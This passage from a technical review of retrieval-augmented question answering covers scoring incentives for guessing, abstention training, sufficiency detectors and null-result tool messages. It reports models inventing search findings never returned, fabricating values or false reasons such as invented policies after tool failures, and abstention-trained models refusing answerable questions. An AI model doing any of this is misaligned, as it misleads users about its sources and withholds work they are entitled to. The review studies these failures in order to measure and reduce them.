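| Abstained | 412 | 102 |
| Score without a penalty | 398 | 510 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | 208 | 122 |

A developer choosing by accuracy alone would pick GPT-4.1 mini, though it made about twice as many errors as Gemini. Gemini scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 0.57, which corresponds to t = 0.36.

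Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing benchmarks are scored, because adding more hallucination tests would leave the dominant leaderboards as they are. Partial credit is not enough if the scoring still favors guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites WildBench, which grades responses to real user conversations on a 10-point scale. Its rubric suggests a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair response with minor hallucinations.

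The incentive argument has limits. A benchmark score is not a training signal, so the argument depends on developers choosing training methods or data that raise the score. That is plausible, but the calculation doesn't show how large the effect is. Models from developers who compete on similar benchmarks also differed greatly in how often they abstained on the *Minecraft* questions.

The penalty also works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a related passage raises a model's confidence in a wrong answer to 90%, the model will give that answer under any cutoff below 0.9. The incentive also does not explain premise denials well. On an ordinary question, denying that the item exists earns the same zero as abstaining, yet step-by-step reasoning without retrieval turned many abstentions into denials. A test with trick questions would reward denial, but that explanation needs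 a separate argument.

### What happens when training rewards abstention

If the habit of answering comes from training, different training should change it. Thakur and colleagues took three models that other researchers had trained to abstain and compared each with the model it started from. Two, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, were trained on pairs of better and worse responses so that they would answer only from the retrieved documents and otherwise abstain. The third, Abstain-R1 3B, was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that meet a given standard.

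Training can reduce a model's tendency to fill the gap. With one search, Qwen2.5 3B abstained on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions, while Trust-Align 3B, which was trained from it, abstained on 89.3%. But training also lowered the share of answerable questions attempted, to 43.6%.

The Trust-Align model was trained to answer only from documents, while the *Minecraft* test also accepts answers from memory, but this difference explains only a small part of the refusals. The model refused 56.4% of the answerable questions, and the search missed the source passage for only 9% of them. For at least 47% of the answerable questions, the model therefore refused even though the search had found the source passage.

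Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, abstained almost as often and still attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues conclude that all three trained models moved along the existing trade-off between abstaining and answering without improving it. Similarly, pushing models along the unanswerability direction made them abstain on both answerable and unanswerable questions. The comparison for Abstain-R1 is harder to interpret because its prompt changed along with its training.

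*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by training a model to answer whenever it has any basis for doing so. The method sorts the training questions into four groups by whether the model knows the answer and whether the passages contain it. A question counts as known if the model gives the correct answer often enough in repeated attempts without passages. GPT-4o judges whether the passages contain the answer.

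The training data pair a preferred response with a rejected one. If either source has the answer, the correct answer is preferred and "I don't know" is among the rejected responses. If neither has it, "I don't know" is preferred and even the correct answer is among the rejected responses, so that training does not reward lucky guesses.

ERA also gives more weight to questions where two added classifiers disagree. One classifier receives the model's activations for the question with its passages, and the other receives those for the question alone. Each divides a total of 1 among s (the answer has support), u (it has none) and a remainder for uncertainty. The conflict between them is

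κ = s₁u₂ + u₁s₂.

If the classifier without passages has s = 0.8 and u = 0.1, and the one with passages has s = 0.1 and u = 0.8, then κ = 0.65. Shin and colleagues describe κ as a conflict between memory and evidence. But they define "support" by whether the passages contain the answer, which the classifier without passages can only predict from the question. So κ seems to measure how much the passages change that prediction.

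The table compares ERA and Divide-Then-Align (DTA), an earlier method that uses the same four groups, on three question datasets. The first three rows give the share of questions the model handled correctly in each situation.

| | Qwen3 8B, DTA | Qwen3 8B, ERA | Llama 3.1 8B, DTA | Llama 3.1 8B, ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model knows: answered correctly | 38.0% | 60.6% | 51.0% | 50.4% |
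| Only the passages have it: answered correctly | 31.9% | 45.4% | 32.2% | 36.7% |
| Neither has it: abstained | 47.6% | 40.8% | 59.6% | 75.9% |
| Share of abstentions that were justified | 56.6% | 71.5% | 48.1% | 50.6% |

With ERA, Llama abstained more often when neither source had the answer, with little loss of correct answers anywhere, so the method did more than trade correct answers for abstentions. For Qwen, ERA mostly made the model answer more often. Qwen gave more correct answers and fewer unjustified abstentions, but it still answered 59% of the questions for which it had no basis, more than with DTA. An overall score that averages answering and abstaining improved for both models, so it does not show this difference.

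Shin and colleagues also tested Qwen on questions about events from 2010 to 2025, drawn from Wikipedia's pages for those years. DTA abstained often but answered poorly, and ERA's answer score was twice as high. The researchers attribute DTA's result to memorized refusal patterns. If they are right, a model can learn from its training data which kinds of questions usually lead to "I don't know" and then refuse similar questions regardless of what the passages contain.

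### Knowledge limits or a judgment of the evidence

That possibility is part of a broader objection to training models to abstain. A model trained this way may learn which questions it tends to get wrong, but not how to judge whether the retrieved passages are sufficient. Abstaining on those questions would help without retrieval, but it could cause false refusals in a system built to answer questions the model does not know.

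How serious the objection is depends on how the training labels are made. If the target is "I don't know" whenever a model fails to answer without passages, the labels reflect only the model's memory. Trust-Align's targets depend on the documents, and ERA's depend on both the documents and the model's memory, so neither method encourages the error as directly. But ERA still uses repeated attempts to decide what the model knows, and mistakes in that test can make its "I don't know" labels wrong.

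Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, evaluated a strict version of the test, which counts a question as unanswerable unless the model gets it right on every attempt. They used Pythia 12B, whose training data is public, and searched that data for documents containing the answers to trivia questions. Of the questions the test labeled unanswerable, 94.7% had an answer in the training data.

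In their full test set, 10,672 of 11,266 questions had one, also 94.7%. Failing the strict test therefore seems almost unrelated to what was in the training data. Kusuma and colleagues conclude that the test measures inconsistency, not missing knowledge. However, a model can encounter a fact in training and still be unable to recall it. For the user's sake, a model that is right only occasionally has good reason to abstain, even if its training data contained the fact. The finding is a stronger argument against calling such questions "unknown" than against training a model to decline them.

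The available training results do not settle the objection. Trust-Align 3B refused far more of the unanswerable *Minecraft* questions than of the answerable ones, so it had not learned to refuse everything. But the two sets ask about different items, and those in the unanswerable set appeared after the model was trained, so unfamiliar subjects, missing evidence or both could explain the difference. A direct test would keep each question the same and replace the passage that contains the answer with a related one that doesn't. A model that had learned to recognize only the limits of its own knowledge would refuse equally often with either passage.

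## Detectors that read the question and the passages

Training a generator to abstain often makes it refuse questions that its passages answer, and many organizations use closed models whose training they can't control. A separate detector leaves the generator unchanged. It reads the question and the retrieved passages and judges whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question. It doesn't need the generator's answer, so it can run first. If the passages are insufficient, the system can search again or abstain without generating an answer.

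### Relevance, sufficiency and support

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, illustrate the task with the question of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. A collection might contain these three passages:

- Director passage: Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*.
- Birth passage: Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969.
- Award passage: *Parasite* won an award in 2019.

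The director and birth passages are sufficient together, but neither is sufficient alone. If the search returns the director and award passages instead, the director's birth year is missing, although both passages are about the film and one names him. A detector that grades each passage separately can easily miss this. It may even score the insufficient pair higher, because the award passage mentions the film and the birth passage doesn't.

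Every retrieved passage can be relevant to a question without the whole set being sufficient to answer it. Earlier systems mostly graded the relevance of each passage. Asai and colleagues (2024) built Self-RAG, a generator that produces special tokens to assess its own work, with a critic that labels a passage relevant or irrelevant. Yan and colleagues (2024) built Corrective RAG, in which a separate evaluator grades each passage as correct, incorrect or ambiguous to decide whether the retrieval needs correcting. Self-RAG's critic could correctly label both the director passage and the award passage relevant.

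Checking a finished answer is a different task because it tests whether the passages support that answer. The check fails if the generator reads the sufficient pair but answers 1970, even though the retrieval was good. It also fails if the generator reads the insufficient pair and answers 1969 from memory, even though 1969 is correct. A pass or fail result alone therefore doesn't show whether the retrieval was empty.

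Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, label an answer supported, refuted or insufficiently supported. In their experiments, a detector performed much better when it read the passages together. They trained the same small language model in two ways on a benchmark built from HotpotQA. The model reached a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the three labels) of 0.889 when it read all the passages at once, but only 0.652 when it scored them separately and the researchers averaged the results.

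### A language model as the judge

The simplest detector is a general language model with a suitable prompt. Joren and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to list the smaller questions it would have to settle, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, then answer them and label the passages sufficient or insufficient. With one worked example in the prompt, the model's labels matched human labels on 93% of the 115 difficult cases that the researchers also used to test abstention.

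Joren and colleagues also tested alternatives that need less compute. FLAMe is a 24-billion-parameter model trained to grade text, and TRUE-NLI is an 11-billion-parameter model trained to recognize entailment. The simplest method checks whether the passages contain the text of the correct answer. The two error columns below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Method | Accuracy | Insufficient passages flagged | Sufficient passages wrongly flagged | Needs the correct answer |
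|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | 93.0% | 92% | 6% | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | 87.0% | 87% | 13% | No |
| FLAMe | 87.8% | 81% | 6% | No |
| TRUE-NLI | 82.6% | 94% | 27% | Yes |
| Text search for the answer | 80.9% | 87% | 24% | Yes |

A running system can't use the last two methods. FLAMe can read only short texts, so the researchers split the passages into pieces of 1,600 tokens and counted them as sufficient together if FLAMe rated any one piece sufficient. This method misses answers whose parts lie in different pieces, and each additional piece increases the chance that FLAMe will wrongly rate insufficient text as sufficient.

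The 92% for Gemini rests on only about 53 insufficient cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 97%. The classifier may also do worse on questions that need several linked facts. It labeled the passages insufficient for 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions, although these questions come from the answerable part of the dataset, which supplies passages meant to support the answers. Gemini answered 49.5% of those cases correctly, compared with 9.6% of the cases that people had labeled insufficient. Memory may explain some of the difference, and some of the dataset's passages may really be inadequate, but the classifier probably also missed answers spread over several passages.

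### Adding the generator's own confidence

Refusing whenever the classifier reports insufficient passages would discard the correct answers that models often give anyway. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the classifier's label with the generator's confidence, a method they call selective generation:

1. FLAMe labels the passages, which gives s = 1 for sufficient and s = 0 for insufficient.
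2. The generator rates its own answer, which gives a confidence c between 0 and 1. For open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers per question and asked the model five times whether the answer was correct. That many calls would cost too much with a closed model, so they asked it for its two most likely answers with probabilities and kept the higher one.
3. A logistic regression learns from past questions how c and s predict a wrong answer. Written as the probability that the answer is right, its estimate is 1/(1 + exp(−(a + b·c + d·s))), where a, b and d are the learned weights.
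4. The system answers if the estimate reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. A higher threshold lowers coverage (the share of questions answered) and usually raises accuracy on the questions that remain.

Because s can only be 0 or 1, the label changes how much confidence the system requires. With invented weights of b = 4 and d = 1, for example, a threshold that requires a confidence of 0.85 when the passages are insufficient requires only 0.60 when they are sufficient. A very confident answer still gets through when the passages don't support it. This suits a system that is allowed to answer from memory, but it doesn't enforce the grounding standard.

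On HotpotQA, the combination was more accurate than confidence alone at most levels of coverage. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma 2 27B at the strictest thresholds and 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro near 70% coverage. On MuSiQue, the label didn't help Gemma, because the regression gave the label a weight of 0. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and Joren and colleagues suggest that its confidence already predicted most of the errors.

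They also tried to train the generator itself to abstain when the passages were insufficient. They trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions, using "I don't know" as the answer to 400 whose passages were insufficient, but its abstention rate on MuSiQue fell from 11.8% to 2.2%.

### Twelve generators with an instruction to abstain

A separate detector has to work better than a simple instruction in the generator's prompt, which is easy to add. Chen and colleagues tested an instruction to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. They gave 12 open models, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones. Individual models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient passages, and the average was 63.6%.

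| Model | Answered despite insufficient passages | Refused despite sufficient passages |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.3% | 11.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.0% | 7.7% |
| SmolLM2 135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |

The result doesn't show that instructions to abstain always fail. All 12 models are small compared with the leading commercial ones, and the content of the passages also matters. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites an experiment by Setiawan where such an instruction worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading, and describes its own result as similar. Fasolino's model always abstained when its passages were completely off topic. Many of Chen and colleagues' insufficient passages are on topic and contain plausible wrong answers, which makes them closer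 to misleading evidence.

### How a test can flatter a detector

To compare detectors, researchers need passages that they know to be insufficient. Chen and colleagues pair each insufficient case with a sufficient one from the same source. They use three kinds of pair, some of which come ready-made from existing datasets:

- Substitution replaces a needed passage with an unhelpful one, such as the birth passage with the award passage.
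- Deletion removes a needed passage, so that only the director passage remains.
- A question swap keeps the passages and changes the question to one they can't answer, such as where the director was born.

They measure pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the detector gives the sufficient side a higher score. Ties count as half, and chance is 0.5.

Each construction can leave a cue that lets a detector predict the label without judging whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question. The clearest example comes from SQuAD 2.0, whose unanswerable questions people wrote to fit the passage. A method that only counts how many of the question's words appear in the passage scores 0.573 on these questions, but 0.993 when the unanswerable questions come from unrelated passages. Despite the higher score, word counting would be close to useless for a question like the one about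 copper horse armor, which shares most of its words with the retrieved pages.

Substitution had a similar problem in HotpotQA. The median replacement passage covered 4.6% of the question's words, weighted by rarity, while the passage it replaced covered 44.8%. A method based only on the lowest-coverage passage scored 0.941. Adding the same 20 passages to both sides lowered this score to 0.510, but a classifier given the passages without the question still scored 0.743, so other cues remained.

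In IIRC, a dataset of questions about incomplete articles, a baseline that simply counted the passages scored 0.891. Qiu and colleagues found a worse case in a pilot test built from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. A baseline that used only text length scored 21% higher than SURE-RAG, so they stopped treating the test as evidence that a detector can judge whether the passages are sufficient.

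SURE-RAG scored 0.895 on its main test, against 0.728 for GPT-4o, but its score fell to 0.837 without retrieval scores that came from the way the test was built. On HaluBench, a collection of answers that may contain unsupported claims, SURE-RAG reached an F1 of only 0.334 for detecting bad answers, against 0.739 for GPT-4o.

### RINSE: three readers and one score

Chen and colleagues built a detector called RINSE that combines three readers, each meant to catch a different kind of gap.

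The content reader checks whether the passages cover every part of the question. It splits the question into overlapping four-token windows and finds the best match for each window in any source, using shared words and a small reranker. The window containing "born" should match the director and award passages poorly.

The span reader uses a small question-answering model to look for text that could be an answer. For each passage, it takes the model's score for the best candidate and subtracts the score for "no answer", then keeps the highest result across passages. If the question is where the director was born, the score should be low because the director and birth passages contain no place name. If the question is when the director was born, the model could mistake the year 2019 in the award passage for the answer.

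The latent reader is the only detector that processes several passages together. It runs Qwen2.5 1.5B on the question and the five best passages, then projects the model's activations onto a direction that separates cases where the passages are sufficient to answer the question from cases where they are not. Lavi and colleagues used the same idea to detect unanswerable questions.

The readers' raw scores tend to rise with the number of passages, just as the best similarity score rises with the size of a collection. RINSE therefore corrects each reader's score h for the number of passages n:

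(h − α − β·log(1 + n) − μ) / σ.

Here α and β describe the trend in the training data, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores after that correction. RINSE adds the three corrected scores with equal weights.

The training sets had at most 22 passages, while some sets in NeoQA, a dataset of invented news, have 120. To measure the effect of larger sets, the researchers padded training examples with passages from other questions. Between 20 and 100 passages, the score rose only about a third as fast as the simple trend predicted, so the formula would have penalized large sets too heavily. They replaced the trend with the measured curve for such sets and also changed the latent reader's training to match how the system uses it. The two changes raised pairwise accuracy on NeoQA from 0.673 to 0.773.

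The comparison included ten earlier methods and GPT-6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model given Joren and colleagues' prompt. Self-RAG's critic, applied to one passage at a time, was the best of the earlier methods.

| Dataset | Source of the gap | RINSE | Self-RAG | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Question swap | 0.684 | 0.752 | 0.799 |
| IIRC | Question and passages may both differ | 0.926 | 0.688 | 0.813 |
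| NeoQA | Deletion | 0.773 | 0.644 | 0.676 |
| HotpotQA | Substitution | 0.853 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| MuSiQue | Substitution | 0.813 | 0.759 | 0.788 |
| Recent Wikipedia articles | Question swap | 0.973 | 0.939 | 0.864 |
| Average | | 0.837 | 0.746 | 0.784 |

RINSE had the best average, and it took a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one Nvidia A100 GPU. The 12 generators took 92 to 855 milliseconds to generate a short answer. For 5% of inputs, RINSE took more than about 600 milliseconds, mostly because of the reranker.

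RINSE's advantage over Self-RAG is fairly convincing, although Self-RAG's critic was not designed to judge whether passages are sufficient. The advantage also held on real search results. When keyword search and embedding search each returned five passages and only one set had all the marked evidence, RINSE preferred that set 81.3% of the time on average, compared with 67.4% for Self-RAG and 80.0% for GPT-6 Luna.

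RINSE's lead over GPT-6 Luna is less certain, because GPT-6 Luna answered only yes or no. It gave both sides of a pair the same label in 26 to 57% of cases, and each tie earned half a point. These figures imply that when the labels differed, they ranked the pair correctly at least 88% of the time on average. A finer score might have closed the gap. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 0.540 when it had to write a label, but 0.664 when the score came from its probabilities for "yes" and "no" after a shorter prompt. That difference is more than twice RINSE's lead over GPT-6 Luna.

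Some of RINSE's own scores also fell in the audit. On IIRC, its score fell from 0.926 to 0.773 when both sides had the same number of passages, almost exactly matching GPT-6 Luna's score on those pairs (0.774). On HotpotQA, its score fell to 0.776 when both sides had equal minimum word coverage, but GPT-6 Luna's score also fell, to 0.709.

### From ranking pairs to refusing questions

Pairwise accuracy compares two versions of the same example, but a deployed detector needs one threshold that works across different questions. That task was also the harder one for Zhang and colleagues' activation readout.

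Chen and colleagues tested RINSE as a gate that decides whether to call the generator, using 12 different generators. On average, the gate reduced the share of questions answered from 63.6% to 51.1% when the passages lacked enough evidence, and from 86.1% to 78.3% when they had enough. It therefore blocked about 20% of the answers given without enough evidence, but also about 9% of those given with enough. The bell-curve conversion used for similarity thresholds gives an AUROC of only about 0.63 on the questions the generators would have answered. The gate reduced generation time by 13.3%.

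A simpler gate can use the score from the reranker that many search systems already run, usually a cross-encoder. Chandradevan and colleagues cite Mondal and colleagues (2026) for this use of cross-encoders. They tested one on questions whose source articles they had removed from the index, and compared it with their predictor based on 14 score statistics and with a language model that filtered the passages and refused if none remained. The table shows the results for searches by Qwen3 8B on Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA. A question counts as flagged if the method refused at least one search.

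| Detector | NQ: unanswerable flagged | NQ: answerable flagged | HotpotQA: unanswerable flagged | HotpotQA: answerable flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score statistics, 5% budget | 16.0% | 5.4% | 37.0% | 7.0% |
| Cross-encoder, 5% budget | 25.7% | 4.3% | 39.3% | 6.0% |
| Cross-encoder, 10% budget | 46.3% | 8.2% | 61.0% | 11.3% |
| Language model judge | 61.1% | 28.4% | 71.0% | 34.3% |

The language model caught the most unanswerable questions, but mainly because it refused so often. By the same conversion, its results correspond to an AUROC of about 0.73 on Natural Questions and 0.75 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.77 to 0.85 for the cross-encoder. A developer who can tolerate many false refusals might therefore do better by lowering the cross-encoder's threshold than by switching to the language model.

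A cross-encoder's performance also depends on its training data. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) compares a cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO, a collection of search-engine questions, with a question-answering model trained on SQuAD that scores its best answer against "no answer". On SQuAD, the question-answering model had an AUROC of 0.86 and the cross-encoder 0.63. On MS MARCO, the cross-encoder had 0.83 and the question-answering model 0.70. RINSE's span reader works like the question-answering model but was trained on Natural Questions, and its pairwise accuracy on SQuAD 2.0 was only 0.635. A published score is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work on another collection.

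### Naming the missing fact

A sufficiency label can also change from one run to the next. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) gives the example of a question about how much Metallica earned from touring in 2004. In one run, the model labeled the text insufficient on the grounds that it gave only the band's total earnings. In another, it labeled the text sufficient, citing the text's figure of $43.1 million for the tour.

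The paper's remedy uses a model to identify what information seems to be missing, then a verifier to check the passages for it. If the verifier finds the information, the passages count as sufficient. This can correct false refusals like the one in the example, but only if the model identifies the right gap.

The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) also lists the missing facts, and is instructed to label passages insufficient even when it could answer from memory. Given the director and award passages, it should list Bong Joon-ho's birth year as missing, so the system can search for that fact instead of repeating the question about *Parasite*.

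## Telling the model that nothing was found

A detector helps only if the system acts on its output. One option is to replace the irrelevant passages with a null result, an explicit message from the search tool that it found nothing reliable. This requires no training and no access to the generator's weights. How much it helps depends on how many failed searches the detector catches and how the model responds to the message.

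Chandradevan and colleagues first simulated a perfect detector to measure the model's response. They tested search agents, which are language models that call a search tool and decide after each result whether to search again or answer.

### Seven agents and a perfect detector

The questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The researchers kept a question only if an ordinary search ranked a passage with the answer in its first 20 results, and if none of the 50 best remaining passages contained the answer after its source articles were deleted. These and other rules left 257 of 2,837 questions from Natural Questions and 783 of 5,918 from HotpotQA, of which the researchers used 300.

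Each agent answered every question twice, once with the full index and once with the answer missing from it. A check of all 266,969 passages returned in the second condition found none that contained the answer. The agents could search up to eight times, and the search tool's description didn't mention null results.

The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each agent abstained, first for Natural Questions and then for HotpotQA. The instruction was one sentence in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that required the model to answer "unknown" when the search results contained no supporting evidence.

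| Agent | Normal results | Normal results plus instruction | Explained null result | Null result with a directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2 / 12.3 | 19.5 / 17.7 | 90.7 / 97.3 | 94.9 / 98.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4 / 41.3 | 33.5 / 51.0 | 99.6 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 / 40.7 | 24.9 / 47.3 | 34.2 / 80.3 | 69.6 / 91.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8 / 2.3 | 11.3 / 16.7 | 1.6 / 4.0 | 6.2 / 4.7 |
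| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4 / 2.0 | 21.4 / 20.0 | 2.7 / 4.7 | 5.4 / 7.3 |
| Search-R1 | 0 / 0 | not tested | 0.8 / 0.7 | 5.1 / 4.0 |

For the two Qwen models and Haiku, the explained null result raised average abstention from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. The instruction raised abstention only to 32.3%. The null result had a weak effect on the seventh agent, the older Sonnet 4.6, whose abstention rose from 4.7% to 7.4% on Natural Questions and from 9.0% to 21.0% on HotpotQA.

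The 51-point advantage over the instruction overstates what a developer would gain by moving a message from the prompt to the tool, because a perfect detector had already judged the passages before returning the null result, while the instruction left that judgment to the model. The paper also reports unchanged accuracy on answerable questions, but a perfect detector guarantees this because it never returns a null result for them.

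### The wording of a null result

The researchers compared five messages. The averages cover the two Qwen models and Haiku. (The paper attributes them to Qwen3-8B and Haiku alone, but they match its detailed results only when Qwen3-32B is included.)

| Tool response | What the agent receives | Average abstention | Haiku on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | The best remaining passages | 24.4% | 15.6% |
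| Soft warning | The same passages after a warning of low confidence | 29.2% | 17.5% |
| Empty list | A result list with no entries | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Bare token | Only the text NULL_RESULT | 79.5% | 25.3% |
| Explanation | The token, then "No reliable results were found for this query" and a note that the index may lack the information | 83.7% | 34.2% |
| Directive | The explanation, then advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% | 69.6% |

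Most of the improvement came from removing the passages. Returning an empty list, with no explanation, produced 55 of the 68 points gained between normal results and the directive. Adding a warning above the passages did very little. A warning leaves the passages in place, and with normal results, 65% of the agents' wrong answers copied text from an irrelevant passage.

The wording still mattered for Haiku, which abstained twice as often on Natural Questions when the message offered "unknown" as a response. It also affected the number of searches. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B made 1.4 searches per unanswerable question with normal results, 4.1 with the explanation, and 1.7 with the directive. The explanation says that this query failed but not when to stop searching.

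Two milder changes had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B. When the tool's description explained the null result in advance, abstention stayed at 92.2% and 96.7%. Another condition apparently showed the retrieval scores next to the normal passages, and abstention was 14.0% and 13.3%, about the same as without scores.

### Agents that answer anyway

Search-R1 is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search, with a reward for matching the correct answer exactly, so answering "unknown" earned no reward. After null results, it searched more, making 4.6 calls instead of 2.9 on Natural Questions, and then answered. In 72% of the wrong cases, its reasoning included a finding that the tool had never returned. In one case, after four null results in a row, it wrote that it had found that Polonius was the father of Laertes. This is true in *Hamlet*, but a reader would wrongly believe that it came from the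 search.

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory, sometimes without using the tool at all. Every search returned a null result, but Opus received one on only 88.3% of the unanswerable questions in Natural Questions and 82.3% in HotpotQA, so it must have answered the rest without searching. Some of Opus's responses to these unanswerable questions gave no final answer.

| Dataset and condition | Correct from memory | Wrong | Abstained |
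|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, normal results | 41.6% | 52.9% | 0.4% |
| Natural Questions, explained null result | 46.3% | 46.3% | 2.7% |
| Natural Questions, instruction | 22.2% | 50.6% | 21.4% |
| HotpotQA, normal results | 41.3% | 49.7% | 2.0% |
| HotpotQA, explained null result | 43.3% | 47.0% | 4.7% |
| HotpotQA, instruction | 29.0% | 44.0% | 20.0% |

When Opus was given null results, about half of its answers were wrong. The scoring compares text with a list of accepted answers, so it probably counts some correct answers as wrong. Even so, the error rate is high for answers without a source.

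Chandradevan and colleagues recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt for these two models, because they responded to it more than to the tool. For Opus, however, the instruction mainly removed correct answers, which fell by 19 points on Natural Questions while wrong ones fell by only 2. Possibly the instruction did not apply to many of the wrong answers because a related passage seemed to support them. The lost correct answers were unsupported by the grounding standard, but if the system may answer from memory, the instruction made it worse. The instruction worked better for Sonnet, whose wrong answers fell by more than its correct ones on both datasets.

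Combining the instruction with a null result might help, since the null result would remove the misleading passages. Chandradevan and colleagues report this combination only for the Qwen models, which already abstained almost every time. Their questions also concern public facts that large models often know. No model could recall a fact from a private manual, and the experiment doesn't show whether Opus would abstain or invent an answer when asked for one.

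### What imperfect detectors deliver

A real detector misses some failed searches. Suppose it returns a null result for a share r of the unanswerable questions. If an agent abstains at rate a with normal passages and at rate b with null results, a simple estimate of its overall abstention rate is

(1 − r)·a + r·b.

For Qwen3-8B on Natural Questions, a is 15.2% and b is 90.7%, so each extra percentage point of recall should raise abstention by about three quarters of a point. The table compares this estimate with the actual results. The detector in the last row flags a search exactly when deleting the articles changed the search results.

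| Detector | Natural Questions: recall | Estimated abstention | Actual abstention | HotpotQA: recall | Estimated abstention | Actual abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score statistics, 5% budget | 16.0% | 27% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 44% | 25.7% |
| Cross-encoder, 5% budget | 25.7% | 35% | 29.2% | 39.3% | 46% | 32.0% |
| Cross-encoder, 10% budget | 46.3% | 50% | 45.1% | 61.0% | 64% | 45.0% |
| Strict language model judge | 61.1% | 61% | 53.7% | 71.0% | 73% | 57.0% |
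| Best possible for one search | 85.6% | 80% | 77.8% | 89.3% | 88% | 71.7% |

The estimate is close on Natural Questions but 14 to 19 points too high on HotpotQA. Recall counts a question as flagged if any of its searches returned a null result, but the agent can search again and answer from the passages it receives. Chandradevan and colleagues drew their own curve through measured results, including those from two simulated detectors with preset recall, and the real detectors fell on or near it. A developer with a similar agent could use such a curve to predict the benefit of a better detector before building it.

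The curve was measured on Qwen3-8B and would mislead a developer who uses Haiku. Haiku made about four searches per unanswerable question on Natural Questions and six on HotpotQA. With the cross-encoder's looser budget, 64.6% and 85.0% of its unanswerable questions involved at least one null result, yet abstention rose by only about four points on each dataset, to 19.8% and 45.0%. The perfect detector had returned a null result for every search. One null result among several sets of passages evidently has much less effect on an agent that keeps searching, so for Haiku the detector would have to be right about a series of searches.

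False refusals also depend on the agent. The researchers set the budgets using Qwen3-8B's queries. At the 5% setting, the score statistics returned a null result for 13.6% of Haiku's answerable questions on Natural Questions and 12.3% on HotpotQA. An agent that searches more gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

The strict judge has no budget, and it refused searches for 28 to 34% of Qwen3-8B's answerable questions. This barely lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy, because the model was only about 30% accurate to begin with, and refusing a search doesn't reduce accuracy when the answer would have been wrong anyway. The loss was larger for Haiku, which answers more questions correctly. The judge refused at least one search for 51.7% of Haiku's answerable HotpotQA questions, and accuracy fell from 54.0% to 45.3%.

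### Declared and undeclared failures

Explicit messages also matter for tools that return records instead of passages. *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, a preprint from September 2026, tests models on 1,024 items across 16 fictional company systems, such as banking and inventory. In each item, the model must call a tool to look up an exact value, such as an account balance, but the tool returns nothing usable. All the names and values are invented, so the model can't answer from memory.

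Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them. A response counts as dishonest if it presents a value that the tool did not supply, or declines but gives a false reason, such as an invented policy. The main results cover the 688 items whose requested value falls within the tool's declared purpose. The table gives the share of dishonest responses with a neutral system prompt and with a typical deployment prompt, which instructs the model to base its answer on the tool's output.

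| What the tool returned | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Status "ok"** | | |
| A redacted value | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| A record without the needed field | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| **Status "error"** | | |
| A server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
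| A timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| **All types** | 10.2% | 14.1% |

With the deployment prompt, none of the 172 responses to a declared error was dishonest. The 45.3% rate applies only to redacted values, where a placeholder replaces the answer. An empty search result is much closer to the 8.1% case. That rate is based on seven of 86 responses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 4 and 16%. The paper's example of an empty result also includes a message that the query returned no rows, so the failure is not completely hidden. An ordinary top-k search may be more like a record that lacks the needed field (14.0%), because it returns related material without the answer.

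An error message doesn't always prevent invention, despite the zero for declared errors. In *SCOPE*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) examined over 1.5 million lines of logs from web research agents and found that some agents invented data after an explicit error, with phrases such as "Let's assume the file contains...". They don't report how often this happened. Their agents were in the middle of long tasks, where stopping at an error means abandoning the work, while each item in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* requests a single value.

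### A required status line

The same preprint tests a remedy in the prompt, which tells the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. The model must write FAILED whenever the tool returned no usable value, and the prompt lists cases such as errors, empty results and redacted placeholders.

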